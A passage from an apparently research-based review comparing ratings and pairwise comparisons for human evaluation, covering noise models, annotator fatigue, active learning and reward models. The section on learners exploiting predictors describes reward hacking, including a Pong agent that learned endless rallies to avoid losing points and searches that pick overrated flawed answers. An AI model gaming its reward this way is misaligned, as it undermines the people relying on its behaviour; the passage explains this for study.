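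The theorem's constants are too far apart to locate the break-even point, however. In the most favourable case, with κ at 1/4, they are 0.0002 and 80. Comparing is certain to beat scoring only if its noise variance is less than an eightieth of a rating's, and scoring is certain to beat comparing only if a comparison has 5,000 times the noise variance of a rating. Every realistic ratio falls between these limits. If the items can lie as far as s from the average, the constants become about 0.00002 and 10,000. For many closely matched items and a large budget, the break-even calculation gives a true constant of π/4, or about 0.79.

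The 2016 version doesn't specify the constants, and Shah and colleagues leave finding the exact threshold to future work. Lee and Courtade later narrowed the range by proving better lower limits in *Minimax Bounds for Generalized Pairwise Comparisons*.

### Estimates from five workers

Error rates for single answers don't show how accurate the final estimates are. For three tasks, Shah and colleagues therefore picked five workers at random from each format, estimated the value of every item from their answers, and repeated this 100 times. They scaled the true and estimated values to run from −1 to 1, then measured the average squared error. They also calculated Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

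| Task | Squared error, comparing | Squared error, scoring | Kendall's tau, comparing | Kendall's tau, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 0.358 | 0.350 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| City distances | 0.168 | 0.330 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| Piano notes | 0.444 | 0.508 | 0.51 | 0.30 |

On the spelling task, scoring had slightly lower squared error than comparing but was clearly worse at putting the texts in order. The difference in squared error is negligible next to the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.12 for comparing and 0.21 for scoring. Still, the two measures can favour different formats. A scorer who counts 9 mistakes in one text and 11 in another may have the order wrong while being nearly right about both. Squared error matters more to a team that needs to know how bad each text is, but if the team only wants the best text, order matters more.

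Comparing was at a disadvantage here because it produced fewer answers. Five workers made 20 spelling comparisons but gave 40 scores, since each comparison used two texts. For piano notes, comparing gave better results than scoring with half as many answers.

The result for city distances is harder to trust. A Kendall's tau of 0.09 means the combined scores of five workers put only 54% of pairs in the right order, which matches the 46% error rate from 2014. In the revised figures, a single worker's scores put 80% of consecutive pairs in the right order, and combining five workers should do at least about as well. But the averages in this table are the same in all versions of the paper, so they probably still reflect whatever produced the old error rate. The true advantage of comparing on this task is probably much smaller.

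### Paintings, captions and translations

Of the more recent studies that test both formats on harder judgements, *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough. Fifteen specialists in Chinese painting judged 150 works on five qualities, such as brush technique and composition. Each specialist worked on one type of painting, rating 50 works from 1 to 5 and then, after a two-day break, comparing 612 pairs of the same works. To give the rating format a fair test, Zhao and colleagues showed the specialists reference paintings for each level of the scale.

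The specialists agreed more when they compared than when they rated. Kendall's W, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, was 0.795 for comparing and 0.697 for rating. But comparing took about 108 hours of their time, and rating about 7.

Much of the gain in agreement may come from the extra data. Each specialist saw each painting in about 24 comparisons but rated it only once on each quality, so random errors could average out more in the comparisons. A fairer test converts the ratings into choices on the same 612 pairs. All five specialists agreed on 42% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly and on 29% when their choices were derived from ratings. Direct comparisons still produced more agreement, although some of the gap comes from ties created by the five-level scale.

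Using more raters would probably have produced an equally reliable ranking in less time. Any two specialists' rankings correlated at 0.74 on average when they compared paintings and 0.62 when they rated them. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the combined ranking of about nine people rating would be as reliable as that of five people comparing. Rating all three types of painting this way would take around 13 hours, instead of 108 for comparing. This assumes that further specialists would agree as well as the first five did, and that agreement is a good sign of quality.

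The comparison also makes pairwise judging look like more work than it has to be. In a trial with an AI model as the judge, Zhao and colleagues found that the ranking had largely settled well before 612 pairs. They still needed ratings, because pairwise judgments alone could not place the paintings on the scale from 1 to 5.

Time per judgement varies a lot between tasks. In a small survey in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026), people took 25 to 29 seconds to rate an artwork and only 8 to 14 seconds to compare two. Comparing was much more accurate for some raters and less accurate for others, but the analysis included only five people, so neither pattern means much. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), comparing was not significantly faster. A rating took about 10 seconds, much of it spent reading the caption. The study's explanation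 is that comparing saves more time when the judgement itself takes a lot of thought. This fits the case for counting items read when reading is most of the work.

Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, separated two things that most studies change together: whether people see two items at once, and what they have to do with them. Professional translators judged the same machine translations in three ways:

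- marking every error in one translation at a time
- marking every error in two translations side by side
- saying which of two translations was better, and whether it was much better, without marking errors

Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, came out as follows:

| Language pair | Marking errors, one at a time | Marking errors, side by side | Choosing the better one |
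|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| English to German | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

Translators agreed most when they saw both texts and marked the errors. Choosing the better text without marking errors produced hardly more agreement than judging one text at a time. Seeing both texts also made translators treat them more equally. When two Chinese–English translations contained the same error, translators marked it in both 27% of the time if they saw the texts separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together.

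So some of the benefit that people attribute to comparing may come from the screen layout. Takagi's experiments with bred faces suggested the same. A system that needs scores can get part of the benefit by showing several items together.

Choosing was the cheapest method. Song and colleagues estimate that it cost about a third less than marking errors one text at a time. It also produced more ties, at 16–19% of pairs compared with about 7%. The loss of detail had little effect on the ranking of whole translation systems. All three methods agreed on the five Chinese–English system pairs. Choosing reversed one result among the five English–German pairs, but that difference was not statistically significant. One weakness of the study is that the translators marked single texts in 2023 and did the side-by-side work in 2024, so their habits may have changed in between.

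### Measuring the noise first

Because the better format varies so much between tasks, Shah and colleagues recommend a pilot. A team collects a few judgements in each format on items whose true values it knows, estimates the noise in each, and then picks a format for the main study.

Suppose a team wants to evaluate ten items on a hundred-point scale. In the pilot, ratings of the same item have a standard deviation of 12, so σ² is 144. When two items differ by 10 points, people pick the better one 76% of the time. A normal curve has 76% of its area below 0.706 standard deviations, so under the Thurstone model s is about 10/0.706, or 14.2, and s² is about 200. The ratio s²/σ² is therefore about 1.4, almost exactly the break-even value of 1.41 for ten items.

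The team should also time its participants and adjust the threshold:

> compare if s² / σ² < (4/π) × d / (d − 1) × (seconds per rating / seconds per comparison)

If a rating takes 12 seconds and a comparison takes 20, the threshold drops to 0.85 and scoring is clearly better. If both take 12 seconds, the two methods are about equally good.

In a pilot with 100 comparisons, the estimate of s² in this example has a standard error of about 40%. Reducing that to 10% would take around 1,500 comparisons. A small pilot can therefore detect a large difference between formats, like the one in the 2014 figures for city distances, but not a small one. When the difference is small, though, choosing the wrong format loses little precision.

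Matters of taste have no known true values. One substitute is to average many people's ratings and treat the result as the truth, but this favours scoring if the raters share a bias. Another is to ask the same people again a week later and see whether their original comparisons or scores better predict the new answers. The team should collect those answers in the form it ultimately cares about, such as choices between two replies if it wants to know which one users will prefer, or yes/no verdicts if it wants to know whether a reply is good enough to send.

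## Fatigue and the number of judgements a person can give

A short pilot measures how noisy people's judgements are when they are fresh, but the main study may keep them working for hours. Fatigue limits the number of judgements because people eventually stop, and it may make them careless before then, which makes each judgement noisier. The system has to learn more from each answer if stopping is the main problem, whereas if people are getting careless, extra answers from the same person add little, and a break or a second person would help more.

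Fatigue can make people answer less carefully and can make them quit, and these two effects can hide each other. If the most tired people quit a survey after ten questions, the answers to question 15 come only from the most patient. The average quality of answers can then stay the same even while each person's answers get worse.

### The working limit in interactive evolution

People manage 10 to 20 generations in a breeding search, and Takagi and Pallez describe 10 to 20 candidates per generation as usual, which gives a total of 100 to 400 ratings. This is a rule of thumb from practice, not a measured threshold. At 10 seconds per rating, roughly what simple tasks took in Shah and colleagues' experiments, that many ratings would take about 17 to 67 minutes.

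Fatigue only partly explains the limit on how many items a user can judge. Screen space limits the number of pictures, and Takagi notes that memory limits the number of sounds or films. Twenty 5-second sounds take 100 seconds to play, so the first ends more than a minute and a half before the last. Playing sounds in pairs shortens that gap to a few seconds but can lengthen the session, because comparing 16 new sounds with their parents means playing 32 sounds instead of 16.

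Tiredness and boredom limit the number of generations a person can judge. Small populations make this worse because they slow the search's improvement, and slow progress is tiring. Pei and Takagi note that fatigue grows with both the number of candidates and the number of generations, so a designer can't avoid it by reducing one and increasing the other.

The number of judgements is also a poor measure of effort. In one-click selection, 20 generations take as few as 20 clicks, but the user still has to look at up to 400 pictures.

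A breeding search also gives the user the closest decisions when they are most tired, because its later candidates are better and more alike. Most surveys avoid this problem. Shuffling the candidates can't fix it in a breeding search, because those in generation 20 don't exist until the user has judged the first 19 generations.

### An illustrative model of carelessness

Suppose that noise variance grows by 1% of its starting value with each judgement:

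> variance of judgement number k = starting variance × (1 + k/100)

The 1% is an assumption chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Under it, the 100th judgement has twice the starting variance and the 400th has five times. An analyst who knows this can weight each judgement by its reliability, which means dividing by its variance. An analyst who doesn't will probably average them all equally. After n judgements, the equivalent number of fresh ones is:

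> weighted by reliability: the sum of 1 / (1 + k/100), for k from 1 to n

> averaged equally: n² / the sum of (1 + k/100), for k from 1 to n

| Judgements given | Fresh equivalent, weighted | Fresh equivalent, averaged equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 69 | 66 |
| 200 | 110 | 100 |
| 400 | 161 | 133 |
| 800 | 219 | 160 |

A session of 400 judgements therefore gives as much information as about 161 fresh ones at best, or 133 if the analyst ignores fatigue and averages them equally. With equal averaging, a session is equivalent to at most 200 fresh judgements, however long it is. If four people give 100 judgements each, together they provide the equivalent of 276 fresh ones, but someone fitting their own hearing aid has to make all the judgements themselves.

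In this model an extra judgement always helps a little, but that stops being true if carelessness sets in suddenly. A judgement with more than about twice the average variance of the earlier ones makes a plain average less precise, so the analyst would do better to leave it out.

Random clicking also shrinks the estimated differences between options, an effect the model leaves out. Suppose A leads B by 1 in Bradley–Terry units, so an attentive person picks A 73% of the time. If a fifth of the answers become coin tosses, A wins only 68% of the time, and the estimated lead falls to 0.78. Collecting more of these answers makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. An allowance for random answers, like the 10% that Christiano and colleagues assumed, corrects it only if the assumed share is about right, and the actual share keeps changing as people tire.

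### Repeated-choice surveys

The largest body of evidence on fatigue in comparisons comes from transport, health and environmental economics. Researchers in these fields ask people to choose again and again between hypothetical options, such as a slow free road and a fast toll road. They then fit a model close to Bradley–Terry:

> log-odds of choosing A = scale × (a − b)

The scale falls when answers get noisier, and the noise variance is proportional to 1/scale². If people tire, the scale should fall as the survey goes on.

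Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found signs of fatigue in a much-cited 1994 study in which people made up to 16 choices. In *Not bored yet*, Hess, Hensher and Daly (2012) analysed five surveys from four countries, with more than 7,000 respondents who made between 8 and 16 choices each. The surveys presented the choices in random order, so a hard question was as likely to come early as late.

None of the five showed a steady decline, and some showed improvement. In one sample of drivers in Atlanta, the scale was 23% higher at the eighth choice than at the first, so the noise variance had fallen by about a third. People seemed to be learning how to do the task, or perhaps working out what they wanted.

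Hess and colleagues suspect that the 1994 result came from repetition. That survey paired the same nine options at random until the answers implied a complete ranking, so people kept seeing options they had already judged. Knockout tournaments and comparison graphs, which are used to collect pairwise comparisons, also show the same items repeatedly. The 1994 survey may therefore be a better guide to fatigue in those designs than the newer, more reassuring surveys.

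Earlier studies had mixed results. Several found that people improved over the first six to ten choices, and some of these found that they then got worse. One study gave people 5, 9, 13 or 17 choices. Compared with people given five, those given nine were more consistent and those given 17 were slightly less consistent.

Other sources find that fatigue sets in a little later or is mild. *Discrete choice experiments*, a primer for communication researchers, reports some evidence that noise and dropout increase as surveys approach 20 choices. *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states* reports that answers got noisier towards the end of the survey. Yet asking fewer people 10 or 15 questions each gave fairly stable results, and asking many people only five looked less efficient. A longer session can therefore be worthwhile even if people tire.

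Tired people may also change what they pay attention to. *Balancing the rota* describes a survey in which nurses made 12 choices between shift patterns. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew as they went on, while their views on pay and night work stayed about the same. They may have discovered how much weekends mattered to them, or they may have started judging by one feature to save effort. We can't tell which from the survey, and a reward model trained on such answers would learn the later emphasis on weekends either way.

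### Half an hour or ninety minutes

BT.500, the International Telecommunication Union's standard for judging the quality of television pictures (ITU, 2023), recommends sessions of no more than half an hour.

For *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue*, Schatz, Egger and Masuch (2012) ran three laboratory studies in which participants judged the quality of audio, video and web pages over connections of varying quality. They tracked fatigue with a questionnaire, blink rate and heart recordings. After 90 minutes of active testing, participants showed measurable signs of fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable, so the researchers recommend 90 minutes as the limit.

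At 15 seconds per judgement, a person can give 120 judgements in half an hour and 360 in 90 minutes. This is close to the customary range in interactive evolution. But the Schatz sessions mixed several kinds of task in a laboratory, which may have kept people alert. Someone judging 360 near-identical items alone at home might tire sooner.

### Labelling over weeks

Some jobs require thousands of judgements. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, mostly as positive, negative or neutral. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The tweets' length and language mix made almost no difference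 to agreement, so harder tweets are unlikely to explain the drop.

For two of the three students, the average run of identical labels also grew over the weeks, from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9. The study presents this as a sign of working on autopilot. The evidence is weaker than it sounds, because with the mix of labels in the final dataset, even a perfectly careful person would produce runs of about 1.6 if the tweets came in random order, and a batch with more neutral tweets would produce longer ones.

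The best predictor of disagreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute, and 0.65 when the first and last labels were more than a day apart. The average gap in the last batch was over 20 days because the students fitted the work around tests and deadlines.

A delay can't cause disagreement by itself, so it probably reflects something else, such as shifting standards or labelling in spare moments. Agreement of 0.98 is also surprisingly high when the line between negative and neutral is so unclear. Perhaps the students sometimes worked side by side and conferred. If so, the early figures were too high, and the real decline was smaller than it looks.

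Another long labelling job showed little decline. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of stock phrasing in research papers, two annotators judged whether passages were annoying, with 80 hidden repeats. One gave the same label again 61 times and the other 67 times. The first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth of the work. The second annotator labelled two batches on different days. That annotator's rate was flat within each batch but rose between them, from 5.6% to 10.0% on one group of papers, so the standard changed more between days than over hours of labelling.

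### People who compare AI answers

There is little direct evidence on fatigue in preference labelling. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) is one of the few studies to report how fast quality declines. It compared three groups of five annotators. One group simply chose between two AI answers, one used a five-point scale, and one used a new format, proposed in the study, that also records hesitation. Quality fell by 0.08 per hour with the simple choice, 0.06 with the five-point scale and 0.03 with the new format.

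If that pattern is real, the simplest format is not the most resistant to fatigue. But with five people per format, one or two unusual annotators could produce the pattern, and the study tested a method that it also introduced.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) shows that people can give careless answers even in short sessions. Participants compared pairs of AI answers and could call one "slightly better" or "much better". The team discarded 151 of 972 judgements (16%) because of failed attention checks, incomplete pairs or other odd behaviour. The 87 people whose answers remained had given only about nine each. Nine comparisons should not tire anyone, so some participants were presumably inattentive from the start.

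Ten participants repeated their comparisons three days later. Their "slightly better" choices were so inconsistent that the team tested its models only on the "much better" ones. Even rested people would give inconsistent answers on close pairs, so this isn't a sign of fatigue either.

Neither study randomly varied session length, which would settle how quickly preference labels deteriorate. Until a study does, the limits from picture testing and choice surveys are the best available guide, though those judgements need much less reading.

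### Two long answers or two pictures

The amount of reading a comparison requires matters more than its format. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators compared pairs of long AI answers to deliberately difficult questions. Simply choosing between two answers took 419 seconds on average, nearly seven minutes. At that pace, a person would make about nine comparisons an hour and need 47 hours to make 400.

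Choosing between two paintings took 10.7 seconds in *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments*, and at that rate a person could make over 300 judgements in an hour. A limit of 400 judgements might suit paintings but not long answers, for which a limit in hours makes more sense.

Asking for detail also adds proportionally less time when the material takes long to read. When annotators of long answers also marked the passages they liked and disliked, each pair took 455 seconds, only 9% longer, because they had already done the hard part of reading carefully enough to have an opinion. Adding the same 36 seconds to judging a picture at a glance would more than quadruple the time needed.

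The painting study also reports that comparing halved the rate of disengagement. This was a difference of one person, as the researchers removed two of seven people from the ratings and one of seven from the comparisons for giving the same response throughout. Everyone rated first and compared afterwards, so practice may explain some of the extra speed in comparing. For abstract paintings, people also agreed less when comparing, with correlations of 0.24 to 0.28 against 0.46 to 0.49 for ratings. Tired or hasty answers could have contributed by then.

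A format can also feel easier without saving time. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, comparing captions saved no significant time, but participants described choosing as more natural and less ambiguous. People might continue for longer with a format that feels easier, as interactive-evolution researchers hoped when they found that users preferred coarse scales. This is still a guess, and testing it would require letting people continue until they want to stop.

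### Signs of fatigue and how they mislead

Speed is the easiest sign of fatigue to record, but people also speed up as they get better at a job. This is apparently what happened with the Setswana labellers, who went from about 20 seconds per tweet in training to under 9 by the sixth batch. Most of that speed-up came early, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after the pace had levelled off. Slow answers are also ambiguous, since a long pause may be careful thought or a break. The team that timed the long answers excluded extreme times for this reason.

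Repeated items test consistency directly, but the result depends on how hard the items are. If a person picks A with probability p each time, independently, then the chance of giving the same answer twice is:

> chance of agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

If a person judges the same pair twice, independently, the two answers should agree 91% of the time when the better item wins 95% of comparisons, 61% when it wins 73%, and 50% when the items are equal. A drop in consistency late in a breeding search may therefore only show that the candidates have become more alike. Repeated pairs can also make people look more reliable than they are, because they may remember their earlier answer, and someone who always clicks the left-hand item is perfectly consistent unless the program swaps the sides.

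A team can't detect modest fatigue with a small number of repeats. Suppose an annotator gives the same label 76% of the time when an item is repeated, like the less consistent of the two annotators in the study of research papers, and the team places 40 repeats in each half of the job. The difference in consistency between the halves has a standard error of nearly 10 percentage points, so consistency would have to fall by about 19 points before the team could be fairly sure it had fallen. Detecting a 10-point fall would take about 160 repeats in each half.

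Attention checks, which are questions with an obvious answer, catch people who aren't reading. Someone clicking at random between two options passes one check half the time and three in a row one time in eight. The checks are less useful for detecting ordinary tiredness, because a tired person can still get an obvious question right while missing a subtle error in a long answer.

Schatz and colleagues' participants gave reliable ratings even though questionnaires and body measurements showed signs of fatigue. These measures record how tired people are, not how well they judge, so a team that stopped at the first sign of fatigue would have lost usable judgements.

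Estimates of noise from a fitted model can also mislead. In a Danish survey that Hess and colleagues analysed, the estimated scale for non-commuters, which falls as noise rises, dropped by 65% between the first choice and the second. That drop is too fast to be fatigue. Many respondents had picked the left-hand option in the first choice, which made their answers easy to predict and so raised the estimated scale for that choice.

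### Breaks, repeated items and random order

As one of several controls, the ITU standard calls for about five dummy items at the start of each person's first session and about three at the start of later ones. Researchers discard the scores for these items, which give people time to settle into the scale. This fits the evidence from choice surveys that first answers can be unusually noisy.

How often people should stop depends on how many judgements each restart wastes. If a break fully restores people in the illustrative model and every new session begins with five wasted judgements, the most productive session is about 33 judgements long. If a restart wastes 20 because people need to reread instructions, the best length is about 70, though anything from 40 to 120 comes within about 5% of the best result. Real breaks probably restore people only partly, and no study above measured how much.

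Breaks also have a drawback that is missing from the model. People may come back with a different standard, as one annotator of research papers did. ITU suggests repeating some items from session to session to check that scores stay coherent. These repeats can also help correct for scale drift and, if there are enough of them, show which stretches of a person's work were noisier and should get less weight.

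Random order stops fatigue from favouring particular items, though it doesn't make anyone less tired. If everyone judges one chatbot's answers in the first hour and another's in the second, an apparent difference between the chatbots could be due to the judges getting tired. Under the ITU standard, the order should be random and balanced so that the effects of tiredness even out across sessions. Shuffling the items separately for each person, which Mathur and colleagues recommend for sequence effects, achieves most of this balance. In comparisons, the program should also randomise which item appears on the left.

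In a breeding search, where the order of the generations is fixed, the user can take a break before the last few. It would also be worth saving the best candidates from several generations and comparing them again the next day, because the user would otherwise make the final choice when most tired.

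## Learning more from a fixed number of judgements

Once a person has given as many judgements as they can, a system can learn more from them only by getting more information from each judgement. It can use their answers to predict how they would answer other questions, or choose questions whose answers will be more informative.

### Predicting the judgements nobody gave

A fitness predictor estimates how a user would score candidates they haven't judged, so that a search can consider many more candidates than the user could. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, built one for the design of a vibrating part in a micromachine. Four simple rules predicted the user's score correctly 77% of the time, which the team counts as a 51% saving in human effort. Four machine-learning methods did well in validation tests but were less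 accurate than the rules on data from real users, because people scored the designs so differently.

Quiroz, Louis and colleagues, in *Reducing User Fatigue in Interactive Genetic Algorithms by Evaluation of Population Subsets*, need only one click per screen:

1. The program breeds 100 candidates and shows the user nine of them.
2. The user clicks the best one.
3. The program scores all 100 by how closely they resemble the favourite.
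4. It breeds the next generation from those scores.

They tested this on Onemax, a standard exercise in which each candidate is a string of 100 zeros and ones and the goal is to have as many ones as possible. A random string has 50 on average. A simulated user always picked the string with the most ones, and after 20 picks the search had reached strings with about 70. A conventional search with ten candidates per generation did about as well but needed 200 evaluations, ten times as many responses. However, the user still had to look at 180 strings, compared with 200 in the conventional search.

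The program can also breed several generations between picks, scoring all of them against the last favourite. With ten generations between picks, the same 20 picks produced strings with 76 to 79 ones.

The predictor is crude, though. A string's score is 100 minus the number of places where it differs from the favourite. If the favourite has 60 ones, a perfect string of all ones differs from it in 40 places and scores 60. A string that matches the favourite except for having zeros in place of 30 of its ones scores 70, although it has only 30 ones. The search improves only because breeding happens to produce a few strings slightly better than the favourite, and the user then picks one of them.

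Accurate picks therefore matter a great deal. When Quiroz and colleagues added random errors as large as the natural differences between random strings, the search stalled at about 60 to 65 ones. Spacing the picks further apart also stopped helping, because one bad pick then misdirects many generations.

In a system by Lee and Cho that Quiroz and colleagues describe, the program sorts a large population into clusters and the user rates one candidate from each. The program then scores the others in each cluster by their distance from the rated candidate. Henmi and colleagues start with a model trained on an earlier user with similar tastes. This speeds up the first generations but can mislead the search if the two users' tastes turn out to differ.

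### When the learner exploits the predictor

A reward model trained on people's judgements can score far more answers than people could read. The learner then looks for answers with high scores, but an answer can score highly either because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Searching harder for high scores therefore turns up more overrated answers.

Suppose the true worth of a chatbot's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The learner picks the answer with the highest score. In the last column of this table, one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that lowers its worth to −2. The reward model was never trained on judgements of such answers and scores them at 6.

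| Answers searched | Winner's score | Winner's true worth | True worth with the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 4.3 | 3.4 | −2.0 |

When a reward model makes ordinary errors, searching harder for a high-scoring answer still finds better answers, though the score increasingly overstates how good they are. When the model instead has a rare flaw that makes it overrate about one bad answer in every 1,000, a light search usually misses those answers, but a heavy search almost always picks one. Testing the model on typical answers wouldn't reveal the flaw, because it would judge nearly all of them correctly.

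Christiano and colleagues saw something similar when they collected all their comparisons at the start of training. Their program for the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, which led to extremely long rallies. Collecting comparisons throughout training helps because people then judge the behaviour that the reward model currently scores highly, where its errors harm training most.

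People can also cause the problem by judging only easy cases. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a robot that should learn to walk but at first mostly falls over. If people only say that standing is better than lying down, the robot learns to stand still. It also needs less obvious comparisons, such as between crawling forward and lying still.

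### Choosing the next question

In active learning, the program uses the answers so far to choose the next question. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) shows that a program that always asks the question whose answer it is least able to predict can end up asking people to choose between options they can't tell apart. Suppose a household robot has to learn how fast its user wants it to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. If the robot asks whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1, a correct answer would rule out half the possibilities, but the user can't see the difference, so the answer is close to a coin toss. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a question with two identical options gets the highest possible score under one popular version of this rule.

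Their alternative also takes the person's own uncertainty into account:

> expected information = program's uncertainty about the answer − person's average uncertainty when answering

Suppose the robot has narrowed the user's favourite speed to 2 or 8, each equally likely. The percentages below are invented to show the calculation, and the last three columns are in bits.

| Question | Picks the slower speed if the favourite is 2 | Picks the slower speed if the favourite is 8 | Program's uncertainty | Person's uncertainty | Expected information |
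|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 or 5.1? | 52% | 48% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| 2 or 8? | 95% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 8 or 10? | 95% | 95% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |

A question is most useful when the person can answer it easily but the program has trouble predicting the answer. Choosing between 8 and 10 is just as easy, but the program learns nothing from it because both kinds of user would give the same answer.

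Here the program doesn't know what the user wants, so it learns most from questions that users with different tastes would answer differently and confidently. As the remaining possible tastes become more alike, the questions that separate them become harder. The earlier finding that close pairs are the most informative doesn't contradict this, because it was about measuring the size of the gap between two particular items.

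In simulations of four tasks, Bıyık and colleagues found that this method learned faster than the older rule and led to fewer wrong answers, especially early on. They then tested it with 15 people on simulated driving and throwing tasks and with 12 people on a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order. People found the new method's questions significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour it learned.

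The same calculation also determines when to stop asking questions. Someone first has to decide how many bits of information a minute of the user's time is worth. The program then takes the expected information from each question, subtracts the value of the time needed to answer it, and stops when the result is negative for every question.

The method depends on knowing how often people make mistakes. If users answer "2 or 8?" correctly only 70% of the time, the question gives 0.12 bits instead of the 0.71 it would give at 95%. A program still set to 95% will assign 95% probability to the wrong speed after one mistaken answer.

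For large reward models, a common shortcut is to train several on the same data and ask people to judge the pairs on which the models' predictions vary most. Christiano and colleagues did this but found that it made the results worse in some tasks. The predictions may vary most on strange pairs that people also find hard to judge.

### Ranking a list

A person who ranks ten items implicitly answers 45 pairwise questions. Haak and Schaer (2025), in *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, tested this approach in a simulation that ordered 1,000 texts by how biased their wording was. After three rounds of ranking lists of ten, the estimated order had a correlation of 0.93 with the true one, while separate comparisons reached 0.92 after 12,000 pairs. By the study's measure of effort, ranking the lists took one eighth as much work.

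That rule is based on the amount of text, so a list of ten counts as five pairs and the 300 lists count as 1,500 comparisons. This makes sense for the language models that Haak and Schaer used as judges, but a person ranking ten texts has to go back and forth between them. Sorting ten items by comparing two at a time takes at least 22 comparisons on average, so 300 lists involve more than 6,500 decisions. The lists save a little under half the work if deciding takes most of the effort, but the saving is closer to the study's figure if reading takes most of it and the person can remember what they have read.

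The pairs implied by a ranking are also less informative than separate comparisons. In the simulations, lists generally gave a less accurate order than the same number of direct comparisons. One reason is that a single mistake can affect many pairs. If a reader puts the best of nine answers last, all eight pairs that include it are wrong. A ranking of nine answers contains at most 18.5 bits of information, about half of what independent comparisons of all 36 pairs could provide.

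When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled the pairs from different rankings together, their reward model overfitted, meaning that it learned quirks of the training data. They solved the problem by treating all the pairs from one ranking as a single training example.

### Comparing whole groups

Kompatscher and colleagues designed an interface for comparing groups of robot behaviours. The program arranges short videos in a circular chart with similar behaviours next to each other. The user selects two groups, watches the videos, removes any that don't belong, and says which group is better. The program then turns that decision into several pairwise preferences. Two groups of eight could give 64 pairs, but the program uses only eight, because using all 64 often left the robot stuck with mediocre behaviour.

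Ten people with experience of reinforcement learning used this interface and an ordinary pairwise one to train a simulated one-legged robot to hop. With each interface, they gave feedback for 21 minutes in total, in seven rounds of three minutes. The results favoured the groups:

| | Pairs | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of the trained robot | 648 | 1,043 |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |

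The group interface also produced 87% more preferences on average, and seven of the ten people trained a better robot with it. But the difference in reward between the interfaces was not statistically significant, and it was smaller than the variation between training runs without real people. When the researchers trained the same robot five times with a simulated user who compared pairs, the final rewards had a standard deviation of 471.

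Other simulations suggest why groups might help. One simulated user compared the groups that the program suggested, while another explored the chart and chose groups that ranged from bad to good. When both were limited to as many preferences as a user comparing pairs, the one who followed suggestions did significantly worse than the pairwise user. The one who explored did somewhat better than the pairwise user, but the difference was not quite statistically significant. So group comparisons seem to help by producing more preferences, and perhaps by letting people find useful comparisons themselves. But the simulated explorer chose groups using the groups' true rewards, which a real person can only estimate by watching.

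Participants found the group interface more efficient but harder to use, and one of the most successful participants called it more mentally demanding. The test doesn't show whether they could have kept going for as long as they could when comparing pairs. A careless decision about a group also creates several wrong preferences at once. Kompatscher and colleagues recommend the interface for trained, attentive users and fewer than 200 behaviours per round.

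### Response time

A computer can record how long each choice takes, which requires nothing extra from the person. In the experiment with tilted bars, response time carried far more information about the size of a difference than the choice did. Psychologists often explain such results with the drift-diffusion model, in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option by a fixed amount. When the difference is large, the evidence builds up quickly, so the decision takes less time.

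If the required amount of evidence stays the same, the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula. The average times also give a way to estimate the difference in latent value:

> difference = 2 × (A's share of choices − B's share of choices) / relative decision time

Relative decision time is the average time for this pair divided by the average for two equally good items.

| Difference | Chance that the better item wins | Relative decision time |
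|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.60 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.39 |

If a reader picks A 20 times out of 20, it is hard to tell from the choices alone whether A's lead is 3 or 5. Decision times help distinguish the two, because they are about a third shorter at a lead of 5 than at a lead of 3.

The formula covers only the time spent deciding, not reading or pressing a button. The results for the tilted bars fit the model if those other steps took about half a second of the 1.4 to 2.2 seconds per choice. When a pair of long AI answers takes seven minutes, differences in reading speed would easily hide a few seconds of hesitation.

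Practice, carelessness and breaks also affect response times, so a system should compare each time with the same person's recent times on material of similar length. Even in the favourable case of the tilted bars, a single response time gave very little information about the size of the difference, so it can supplement a graded comparison but hardly replace one.

### Thumbs first, comparisons later

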